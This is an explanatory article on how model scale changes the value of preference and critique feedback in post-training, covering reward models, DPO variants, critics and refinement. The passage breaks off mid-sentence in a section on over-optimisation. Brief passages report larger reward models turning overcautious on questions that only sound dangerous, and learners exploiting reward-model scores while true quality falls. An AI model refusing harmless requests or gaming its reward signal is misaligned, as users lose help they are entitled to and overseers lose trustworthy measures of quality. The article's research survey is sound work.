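# How Model Scale Changes the Value of Critique and Preference Feedback

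## What are preference feedback and critique feedback, and what does scale mean here?

Large language models first learn to predict the next word in enormous collections of text. A second phase, post-training, turns the resulting model into a usable assistant, and much of it depends on feedback about the model's answers. The person or model that judges the answers is the overseer. The overseer gives preference feedback by comparing two or more answers and marking the better one, without giving a reason. A critique is the overseer's written description of what is wrong with an answer. The model being trained or corrected is the learner. Papers on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its attempts, call the learner the policy.

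Industry has used preference feedback for longer than critique feedback. Preferences are the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides current post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Critiques have no stage of their own in this scheme, and developers use them in several quite different ways.

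### One faulty answer, judged three ways

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and 0 if the list is empty. The learner writes:

```
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

This works for any list with something in it. Given an empty list, it divides by zero and crashes.

An overseer who gives a preference compares this answer with another that first checks for an empty list, and marks the second as better. The label records only that choice, so the developers cannot tell whether the overseer noticed the crash or merely liked the layout. Even if both answers had been wrong, one would still have been marked as better. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the content of such a label at a single bit. This is a maximum, since a predictable label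 carries less information.

A critique of the same answer might read: "If the list is empty, its length is 0 and the division fails. Return 0 before dividing." This tells the learner where the bug is, what causes it and how to fix it. Song and colleagues describe such text as richer than a score and cheaper than a full worked solution. But an overseer may also report a bug that does not exist, and a learner that acts on that critique will damage a working function.

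A developer could also run the function on an empty list and get an error message: division by zero, line 2, with the input that caused it. This is environment feedback, text produced by running the answer, and the only human judgment involved is the choice of test. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses runtime errors like this because they show what went wrong, while a score alone shows only whether an attempt failed. The message is reliable for the input tested, but it gives no information about other inputs or how to fix the error. If the developer keeps only the fact that the test failed, the feedback becomes an outcome reward, which is a score, often just right or wrong, that an automatic check gives to the whole answer.

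Some flaws rarely turn up in tests. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the task is to open a file only if it lies inside a directory called "/safedir". The learner's code checks whether the file's path starts with that name, so a path into "/safedir_old" would also pass. The critique points out the danger of similarly named directories and links that redirect to another location, and recommends a stricter comparison. A programmer who had not thought of this attack would not have written a test for it.

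A task is verifiable if a machine can check the answer, as with arithmetic or programming problems that come with tests. Writing an essay or a story is an open-ended task, with many acceptable answers and no automatic check, so all the feedback has to come from preferences and critiques.

### How a preference becomes training

To train on "this answer is better than that one", developers need a rule that turns comparisons into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at

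$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Neural networks produce numbers of either sign, so developers write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be anything. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. As Lambert points out, only differences matter: adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself.

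Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each answer's reward plus a random error, and that these errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution). Under this assumption, all disagreement is noise around a single ranking. That is harmless for the averaging function, but it fits essays less well, because two careful readers may want different things.

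A reward model supplies the scores. Developers take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. For each pair, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, the loss that training tries to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the reward model scores the safe averaging function 1.5 and the crashing one 0.5, the loss is 0.31. Reversing the scores increases the loss to 1.31, and training reduces it by raising the safe function's score relative to the crashing one's.

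Now the learner writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left to itself this process would drift, so the standard objective includes a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the learner's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over answers the learner writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it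 was trained on, and an unrestrained learner can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Past some point, the reward-model score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Say the starting model writes the crashing function 80% of the time and the safe one 20%, and the reward model puts the safe one a point ahead. With $\beta = 1$ the ideal learner writes the safe version about 40% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.5$ about 65%. The result depends on the starting model as well as on the feedback. An answer to which the starting model gives no probability at all stays at zero, however high its score.

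Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference, so it cancels. Putting what is left into the reward model's loss produces a loss for the learner itself:

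$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Developers can minimise this loss on a stored set of pairs, without having the learner generate new text during training. In DPO, the learner is also its own reward model, so an experimenter cannot enlarge one while holding the other fixed.

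### What people do with a critique

There is no equally standard way to train a learner on critiques. Their oldest use in this field is to help a person judge a model's answers. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) starts from the idea that confirming a bug is easier than finding one. One of its examples uses a story about a hard-working king, whose last words reveal that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. Asked for the setting, the model answers that it is a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention the video game. A labeller who had skimmed the story might well have accepted the answer, but with the critique they only need to check one line. Their verdict then goes into training as usual, so the critique improves the label, but the learner is not trained on the critique itself.

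A model can also write such a critique, in which case it is called a critic. (Zeng and colleagues also describe an unrelated kind of critic, used in some reinforcement learning algorithms, which is a network that estimates future reward and writes no text.) The critic of McAleese and colleagues takes in a question and an answer and returns comments attached to quoted passages of the answer. They built it because they worry that, as models scale, even seasoned experts will become unable to assess the output reliably, which they expect to happen.

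The learner can also be given the critique directly and asked to try again, producing a new answer called a refinement. A second attempt may be better even without a critique, so Saunders and colleagues separate conditional refinement, in which the learner sees the critique, from direct refinement, in which it sees only its earlier answer. The difference in quality between the two measures how much the critique helped. *RefineBench* (2025), a test of refinement ability, makes a similar distinction and adds an intermediate case, in which the learner is told about some of the points on a checklist and has to work out the others alone.

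Refinement fixes one answer but doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user who asks for an average may get the same crash. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make the improvement last. A model writes several refinements based on a human critique, and a model picks the one that best takes the critique into account. Fine-tuning then trains the learner to produce that refinement from the original prompt, without the critique. After enough such examples, the learner should write the safe function on its first attempt.

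Song and colleagues explicitly aim for this. The learner may see critiques during training, but it is scored on first answers given without a critique. Their reason is that a deployed model can often run its code and read the error, but usually has no person there to give a helpful comment. One of their methods rewards the learner for giving its corrected answer straight away, and another trains it to predict the critique. Hübotter and colleagues work at the level of single tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its text.

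Developers can instead keep the critique in the training input, which teaches the model a different skill, following critiques. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) warns that the model may then follow wrong critiques too. The survey orders training methods by how much of the overseer's language they keep, from whole critiques, through scores for single reasoning steps, to a bare preference. One advantage of compressing feedback is that short labels are easy to collect in bulk.

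### Which quantity is growing?

Scale usually means the number of parameters in a model (its adjustable weights) or the computing power used to train it, but papers measure it differently. McAleese and colleagues report the size of their critics as a fraction of the computing power used for GPT-4's initial training. Saunders and colleagues could not compare their models directly, so they use "model scale" to mean prediction error after fine-tuning, where lower error indicates a more capable model.

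Scale is harder to define because it can refer to the size of the learner, the reward model that scores its answers, or the critic that writes about them. It can also refer to the amount of feedback, which developers can increase without enlarging any model. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) treats model size and data as separate components. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) varies the size of the reward model, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, separately from the number of preference pairs, which goes up to about 15 million.

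Scale can also refer to the gap in ability between learner and overseer, which depends on both. If a company trains ever larger learners with the same pool of human labellers, the gap changes even though the labellers don't, and they eventually become weak overseers, less capable at the task than the learner. If one model serves as both learner and critic, a larger model changes both, so the gap may hardly change. The gap also differs between tasks, so the same programmer can be ahead of a model on security but far behind it on speed.

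This is why the question "does feedback help more at scale?" has no single answer. In the averaging function example, a larger learner may handle the empty list unprompted, so a critique about empty lists would not help it. But it may also be much better at acting on a critique of some subtler fault. With the learner held fixed, a larger critic might find that subtler fault, while another hundred thousand preference pairs might neither find it nor help the learner act on a critique of it. Learner size, critic size and the amount of feedback all count as "scale", and increasing them could easily have opposite effects on the value of feedback.

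### Two ways to count the benefit

Even with the growing quantity named, the answer can turn on arithmetic. Absolute gain is the number of percentage points of accuracy, or of win rate against some rival, that a kind of feedback adds. The share of errors removed is that gain divided by the error rate before training. If accuracy goes from $a_0$ to $a_1$, it is $(a_1 - a_0)/(1 - a_0)$. In this invented example, two learners get the same feedback:

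| Learner | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Absolute gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 33% |
| Large | 85% | 94% | 9 points | 60% |

The feedback produced less than half as much absolute gain for the large learner as for the small one, but it removed nearly twice the share of errors. The large learner had only 15 points left to gain, so its smaller absolute gain is partly due to the test's maximum score. A report that bigger models "benefit less" may reflect little more than this limit.

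The share of errors removed becomes unreliable when few errors remain. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) uses a common school mathematics test with 1,319 problems. On this test, a rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% removes half of the errors but amounts to only about 13 problems, few enough for luck or a handful of faulty answer keys to matter. The measure often cannot be used for open-ended tasks. Losing a comparison does not make a story wrong, so studies of writing mostly have to use win rates.

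## Do larger reward models judge answers better?

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer labeled better, so random guessing gets 50%. Some labels record which answer a person or another model preferred, while others come from an answer key. The effect of model size is quite different for the two kinds of label.

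### What ten times the parameters bought in 2022

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven reward models at the AI company Anthropic. The smallest had 13 million parameters and the largest 52 billion. The labels came from crowdworkers, who chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For this helpfulness data, accuracy roughly followed a formula:

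$$A \approx 0.72 + k_P \log\frac{P}{P_0} + k_D \log\frac{D}{D_0}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. The reference values are $P_0$ = 100 billion and $D_0$ = 80,000, and the fitted weights are $k_P = 0.007$ and $k_D = 0.015$. A reward model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons should therefore agree with the crowdworkers about 72% of the time.

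Bai and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm in their formula, and the size of the gains depends on it. Elsewhere in their appendices, they convert between two rating scales using $\log 10/400 \approx 1/174$, which is true only of the natural logarithm. If they used the natural logarithm here too, ten times the parameters adds $0.007 \times 2.303$, or 1.6 percentage points, and ten times the data adds 3.5. In base 10, the gains would be 0.7 and 1.5 points. In either base, ten times the data adds as much as about 140 times the parameters.

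A gain of 1.6 points removes only about 6% of the errors made by a 72%-accurate reward model. But nobody knows how many of those errors any reward model could avoid. On a sample of about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, though they suspected that this sample was harder than most. The formula also does not fit an existing dataset of summary comparisons, where accuracy changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters and followed no simple trend.

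Larger reward models were also better at balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, a benefit the formula leaves out. The models had to learn both which replies were helpful and which were harmful, and these goals often conflict. When the team gave the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. All the models were less accurate when both replies in a pair were good, which suggests that judging replies gets harder as the model being trained improves.

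### Fifteen million forum votes

Human labellers are too slow and expensive to supply enough data to show such trends clearly. For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team instead used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired replies to the same question that had different net votes and counted the one with the higher net vote as the winner. This gave about 15 million pairs. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on one pass through these pairs.

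They then measured the Bradley-Terry loss, which is used to train reward models, on twelve test sets unrelated to StackExchange. This loss depends on each judgment's confidence as well as its correctness. The test sets fall into three groups.

Three of the sets are adversarial, meaning that the worse answer is built to look good. It may contain a planted factual error, or be well written but off topic. Bai and colleagues' reward models were fooled by such an answer to a question about how American presidential elections work, scoring a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors much higher than an admission of not knowing. On WorldPM's adversarial sets, loss fell as a power law at all three model sizes, so each doubling of the training data cut it by about the same fraction.

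On six other sets, covering programming, mathematics, exam knowledge and precise instructions, an answer key or an automatic check decides which answer is right. Size mattered much more on these sets. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on one programming set and on the instructions, but its loss rose on a harder programming set and on graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion model improved on all six. Wang and colleagues call this emergence, but three sizes are too few to tell whether the ability appears suddenly or builds up gradually between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

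A likely reason for the difference is that judging which of two physics answers is right requires some knowledge of physics. Training on forum votes may lead a reward model to favour correct answers, but most of the knowledge has to come from its original training. In one of the team's side experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the mathematics site did about as well on general tests as one trained on all of StackExchange, so a model seems to learn something other than subject knowledge from the votes.

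The last three sets are subjective. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, labelled one of them. Trained annotators labelled another, called HelpSteer2, and GPT-4 labelled the third. Loss on these sets soon levelled off or rose during training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was clearly worse than the other two, but the 72-billion model was no better than the 7-billion one.

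The safety tests in the appendix fit none of these patterns. On one test set about harmful requests, more training lowered the smallest model's loss but raised the largest model's. The team attributes this partly to the larger models becoming too cautious about questions that only sound dangerous.

### Why did the subjective tests stop improving?

Wang and colleagues suspect the tests. People and AI judges often favour long answers with plenty of headings and bold type, and if the larger model relies less on such features, it will disagree with them more often. To check this, the team measured four features of each answer: its length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They then predicted the label from

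$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z,$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two reward-model scores and $Z$ holds the differences in style. They fitted the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the test labels. If the judges simply liked long answers, the second term accounts for that, and the remaining loss shows how well the scores predict the rest of the choice. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives the result without style control.

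Controlling for style made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the difference grew with model size and training data. With this control, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one overall, though it still trailed slightly on the GPT-4 labels.

Reliance on length also declined during training. On held-out StackExchange pairs where the longer reply had won, accuracy was 82% almost from the start. Where the shorter reply had won, it began at 57% and climbed slowly. The link between length and the model's score weakened with more data and larger models, but it remained stronger than the link between length and human votes, so even the large model was not fully neutral about length.

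Two tests that use an AI judge give further support. The team had reward models pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt, then submitted the winners to both tests. In Arena Hard, the judge's instructions favor concise answers, and results kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. In AlpacaEval, the judge is asked only for the best output, and results for the 72-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.6 million pairs. Both tests used the same reward model, so the judge's instructions alone can determine whether a trend appears.

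Some labels are also wrong. One Chatbot Arena question is whether $a + c$ must divide $b + d$ whenever $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. It need not, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The voter chose a false proof that it must. WorldPM scored the correct counterexample 2.6 points higher, which gave it a loss of 2.67 on this pair. A reward model that scored both answers equally would have had a loss of only 0.69. On mislabeled pairs like this one, the more strongly a reward model favors the correct answer, the higher its loss.

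Style can't be the whole explanation, though. Results for the HelpSteer2 labels, which trained annotators produced under strict guidelines, barely changed under style control and also showed no improvement with training. Even on the other two sets, controlling for style revealed a benefit from larger models but not from more data. Wang and colleagues leave this question open.

A 7-billion model trained on StackExchange votes agreed with Chatbot Arena visitors 62.8% of the time after 800,000 training pairs and 63.1% after 2 million. The remaining disagreement was clearly not all noise, because *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reached 70.6% on the same Chatbot Arena pairs with an 8-billion Qwen3 model and a different collection of preferences. Qwen3 is a newer family, so the gain may not come entirely from the data.

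A larger model can also learn some of it. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three standard preference data sets, without the forum votes. With style controlled, the 72-billion-parameter models agreed with Chatbot Arena visitors 1.4 to 2.0 points more often than the 7-billion-parameter models. That is close to the 1.6 points that the 2022 formula gives for a tenfold increase in parameters.

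The best explanation is probably that the groups of people judging the answers have different preferences, of which preferences about length are the easiest to measure. A reward model trained on fifteen million StackExchange votes learns very precisely what those voters like in answers to technical questions, but beyond some point the extra precision doesn't help it predict what a Chatbot Arena visitor will like. The team controlled only for length and formatting, so differences in tone or culture could also contribute. For HelpSteer2, it is unclear from the evidence whether different preferences or noise is the cause.

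### Can better data replace size?

To improve the data, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after filtering them in stages. Human annotators first verified a small set, using search engines to check factual claims and running code to see if it worked. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human examples as a guide. The researchers repeated these steps, focusing on the kinds of pairs that the current reward model got wrong. A final stage extended the process to the rest of the data without further human work.

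The table gives results for four Qwen3 models trained on the same 26 million pairs, and for the best earlier open reward model. The last two columns are parts of the *RewardBench 2* test (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). In "Facts", the reward model must pick the one accurate answer out of four. "Ties" uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To score well, the model must rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring some right answers to others.

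| Reward model | Average of seven tests | Chatbot Arena | Facts | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 65.3 | 58.2 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.8 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.6 | 79.8 | 72.9 |
| Earlier model (INF-ORM), 70 billion | 73.8 | 64.2 | 74.1 | 86.2 |

On average, the 1.7-billion-parameter model beats a model about forty times its size. It still loses on two of the seven tests, including RewardBench 2 as a whole, where it scores 68.3 against 76.5. This loss matters because most of RewardBench 2's prompts were previously unpublished, so it is the test least likely to overlap with the public training data. The ties category accounts for most of the gap, and the facts and safety categories account for much of the rest. With the data fixed, larger models also still scored higher in every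 column, including agreement with Chatbot Arena visitors.

The choice of starting model can matter more than either. An 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family, trained on the same pairs, averaged 85.8, 6.5 points above the Qwen3 model of the same size. The Llama model also beat the 70-billion-parameter model on all seven tests.

Adding data without human checking barely helped. In an earlier version of the project, 12 million additional uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the small data set the team started with. In a separate comparison, filtering the data with language models alone added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3. The gain also depended on how the annotators worked. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full procedure, with guidelines, search and other tools, improved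 it by 3.2.

In WorldPM, Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to discard doubtful preference pairs from the training data. This filter raised a model trained on Quora votes from 66.1 to 76.1 on one general test, about level with a model trained on StackExchange. It hardly improved the results for StackExchange itself, which moderates its content strictly and so probably had less to clean up.

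Malik and colleagues come closest to fairly comparing the effects of model size and training data. They trained reward models with about 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same preferences, starting from either Meta's Llama Instruct models or Tulu, a version of Llama fine-tuned by the Allen Institute for AI. They used two data sets, one of 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and one of 80,000 curated pairs. The first two columns below show the change in score from enlarging the model when training on both data sets. The third shows the change from adding the curated pairs to the GPT-4o pairs when training the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model.

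| Part of RewardBench 2 | Larger model (Llama) | Larger model (Tulu) | Added data (8-billion Tulu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | +7.0 | +7.5 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics | +8.2 | +9.9 | −4.4 |
| Ties | +11.9 | +22.5 | +4.5 |
| Precise instructions | −2.5 | −1.9 | +3.2 |
| Safety | −1.2 | −2.9 | +8.7 |
| Staying on topic | −4.2 | −11.1 | +17.6 |
| Average | +3.3 | +4.0 | +4.7 |

Increasing model size and adding training data improved different skills. The larger Tulu model was better at judging facts and mathematics and at handling ties, while adding the curated pairs mainly helped with safety and with spotting answers that had drifted off the question. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on both data sets had a higher average score (68.2) than the 70-billion-parameter model trained only on the GPT-4o pairs (66.2), but the curated pairs did not make up for its smaller size when it had to catch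 factual errors.

Some of the drops are weak evidence. The precise-instructions category has only 160 prompts, so a 2.5-point drop is four prompts. The 11-point drop on staying on topic is too large to dismiss this way, and it conflicts with WorldPM, where larger models did not get worse at spotting irrelevant answers. The team searched widely for good training settings at 8 billion parameters and then reused the best ones at 70 billion, so the settings may not have been the best for the larger models.

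With the right training, a small model can have more knowledge of a particular subject than a large one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.6 on mathematics, above both 70-billion-parameter models, and the Qwen model it started from was already strong at mathematics. Parameter count is partly a stand-in for what the starting model has learned.

All of these figures measure how well a reward model picks between finished answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also varies reward-model size, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but measures what happens when a system optimises its answers against the reward model's scores. The two kinds of result can differ. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on their test was a good predictor of which reward model would pick the best of 16 answers, but a much poorer predictor of how well a model would perform after reinforcement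 learning.

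## Do larger models gain less from preference training?

In 2022, larger models did not seem to gain less from preference training. Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then tested the models on trivia, common sense, exam knowledge and story completion, skills the preferences were not about. When the test prompts contained no worked examples, training lowered the small models' scores, a loss of ability that researchers call an alignment tax, but raised the scores of the two largest models (13 and 52 billion parameters). When the prompts did contain examples, the two largest scored about the same as before training.

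The same pattern appeared on HumanEval, a test in which models complete short Python functions. Nobody had asked the crowdworkers to test programming, so the large models probably improved because they got better at following instructions. The improvement was modest, and adding a couple of code examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better.

Size may not fully explain the tax. Almost all the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. Small models write quite different answers, so the reward models were scoring text unlike their training data, and the small models' training runs were often unstable.

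Preference training doesn't reliably lower the general performance of more recent small models. When Li trained Qwen2.5 models with DPO on arithmetic preferences, their average on three general reasoning tests fell by less than 0.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 0.2 points at 7 billion. Averages can hide larger changes, though. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), DPO lowered the average score of SmolLM-3B only from 4.84 to 4.70, but its writing score fell from 3.80 to 2.90 while its reasoning score rose.

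Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, found that preference training can reduce a model's accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using DPO with an added term that keeps the preferred answers likely. Most of the pairs favoured long analytical answers. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points at extracting three facts from a filing, by 3.5 points at writing commands for a search tool, and by 30 points at sorting questions into five categories, where the right answer is a bare label. Yuan suspects that accuracy falls more when a task's answer format is further from that of the preferred answers, though three tasks are too few to establish this.

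DPO can also make the preferred answers less likely. Its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so a model can reduce the loss by making both less likely, as long as the rejected answer falls further. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measures this drift on Anthropic's preference data. The drift was −11.9 for a 410-million-parameter model, −6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B and only −0.1 for LLaMA-7B. The two 7B models therefore differed from each other about as much as the Qwen model differed from the small one.

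### Smaller gains in reasoning

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, trained models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters against the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. They tested the models' reasoning on MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The average gain from training fell steadily with model size, from 4.4 points for the smallest model to 1.9 for the largest.

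The reward model learned from preferences only for general chat, which made up about 40% of the data. For the rest, which was mathematics and programming, it learned from labels marking whether an answer was right. Since all three tests are in reasoning, the decline may be better evidence about learned judgments of correctness than about human preferences.

The team also used the 9-billion-parameter learner to compare reward models of two sizes. The table gives scores after training with four sampled answers per prompt. GSM8K tests school mathematics and MMLU tests exam knowledge.

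| Reward model | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| 9 billion | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 |
| 32 billion | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 |

The larger reward model did better on all four reasoning tests but slightly worse on MMLU. On AlignBench, a test of general chat, the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one fitted noise in the human preferences. This is consistent with WorldPM, where larger reward models were better at judging correctness but not clearly better at predicting subjective choices.

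Longer training did not help much either. The reward-model score kept rising over more than 200,000 prompts, but accuracy on most reasoning tests rose quickly and then levelled off.

### A change of ranking between 3 and 7 billion parameters

Li's study adds a comparison of training methods. He trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on preferences built from GSM8K's training problems, and tested them on the GSM8K test set. Besides DPO, he tried three of its variants. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared one, which aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser. KTO uses answers marked individually as good or bad, so it does not need pairs. SimPO drops the frozen copy of the starting model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length $|y|$:

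$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l|x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the lead that the winner should have. Li also fine-tuned learners on correct worked solutions, without preferences.

At 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning on solutions scored highest and SimPO scored lowest, below the untrained model. At 7 billion, SimPO scored highest and fine-tuning lowest. The table below compares models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, whose untrained versions scored 31.2% and 75.8%. The last two columns are calculated from Li's accuracies.

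| Method | Gain at 1.5 billion | Gain at 7 billion | Errors removed at 1.5 billion | Errors removed at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.9 | 8.0 | 26% | 33% |
| IPO | 21.1 | 5.5 | 31% | 23% |
| KTO | 20.0 | 4.4 | 29% | 18% |
| SimPO | 7.5 | 10.0 | 11% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 23.2 | 0.6 | 34% | 2% |

DPO raised the smaller learner's accuracy from 31.16% to 49.08% (17.9 points) and the larger learner's from 75.82% to 83.85% (8.0 points). The larger learner gained less than half as many points, but it also started with a lower error rate, 24.18% compared with 68.84%. DPO removed 33% of the larger learner's errors and 26% of the smaller learner's.

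The evidence for this reversal is weak. With IPO and KTO, both measures fall. Even for DPO, the difference between 26% and 33% is not much larger than chance could produce. With 1,319 problems, the sampling error is about one point on each accuracy at 7 billion parameters and up to about six points on the 33% figure.

The scoring rule can also change whether DPO appears to help or hurt. Li's main figures use a strict rule, which counts an answer only if it has the expected form. A more flexible rule extracts a number from whatever the model wrote. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. In one run, DPO raised its strict score by 6 points but lowered its flexible score by 20.

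At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% under the strict rule and 81.0% under the flexible one, which must sometimes have picked the wrong number. Fine-tuning on solutions scored lower under the strict rule (76.4%) than under the flexible one (80.3%). Either rule can miss a correct answer, so the higher score is probably the fairer estimate for each method. By the higher scores, SimPO still ranks first, but it leads DPO by less than a point, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 9.4 points to 5.5.

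The study also has a single author and covers a single model family. The preference pairs come from the same kind of problem as the test, and Li did not use human preferences. At 7 billion parameters, he trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3 billion, but he lacked the resources to repeat that comparison at 7 billion. A software bug made repeated runs identical, and he reran only the smaller models after fixing it.

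Li used the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, for every model size. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found that the best learning rate varied with size and fell as models grew from 1.7 billion parameters upward. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained with the best settings beat the starting model in about 73% of comparisons, while the worst settings made the model worse than it was before training. A comparison that uses the same settings for every size may therefore partly reflect how well those settings suit each size.

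### What over-optimisation does to the gain

Too much training can also make a learner worse. The standard account is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so these OpenAI researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons and then optimised answers against the smaller models' scores.

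They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the learner writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, with no change to the learner's weights. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original learner's by

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the learner before optimisation. The gain in gold score closely followed

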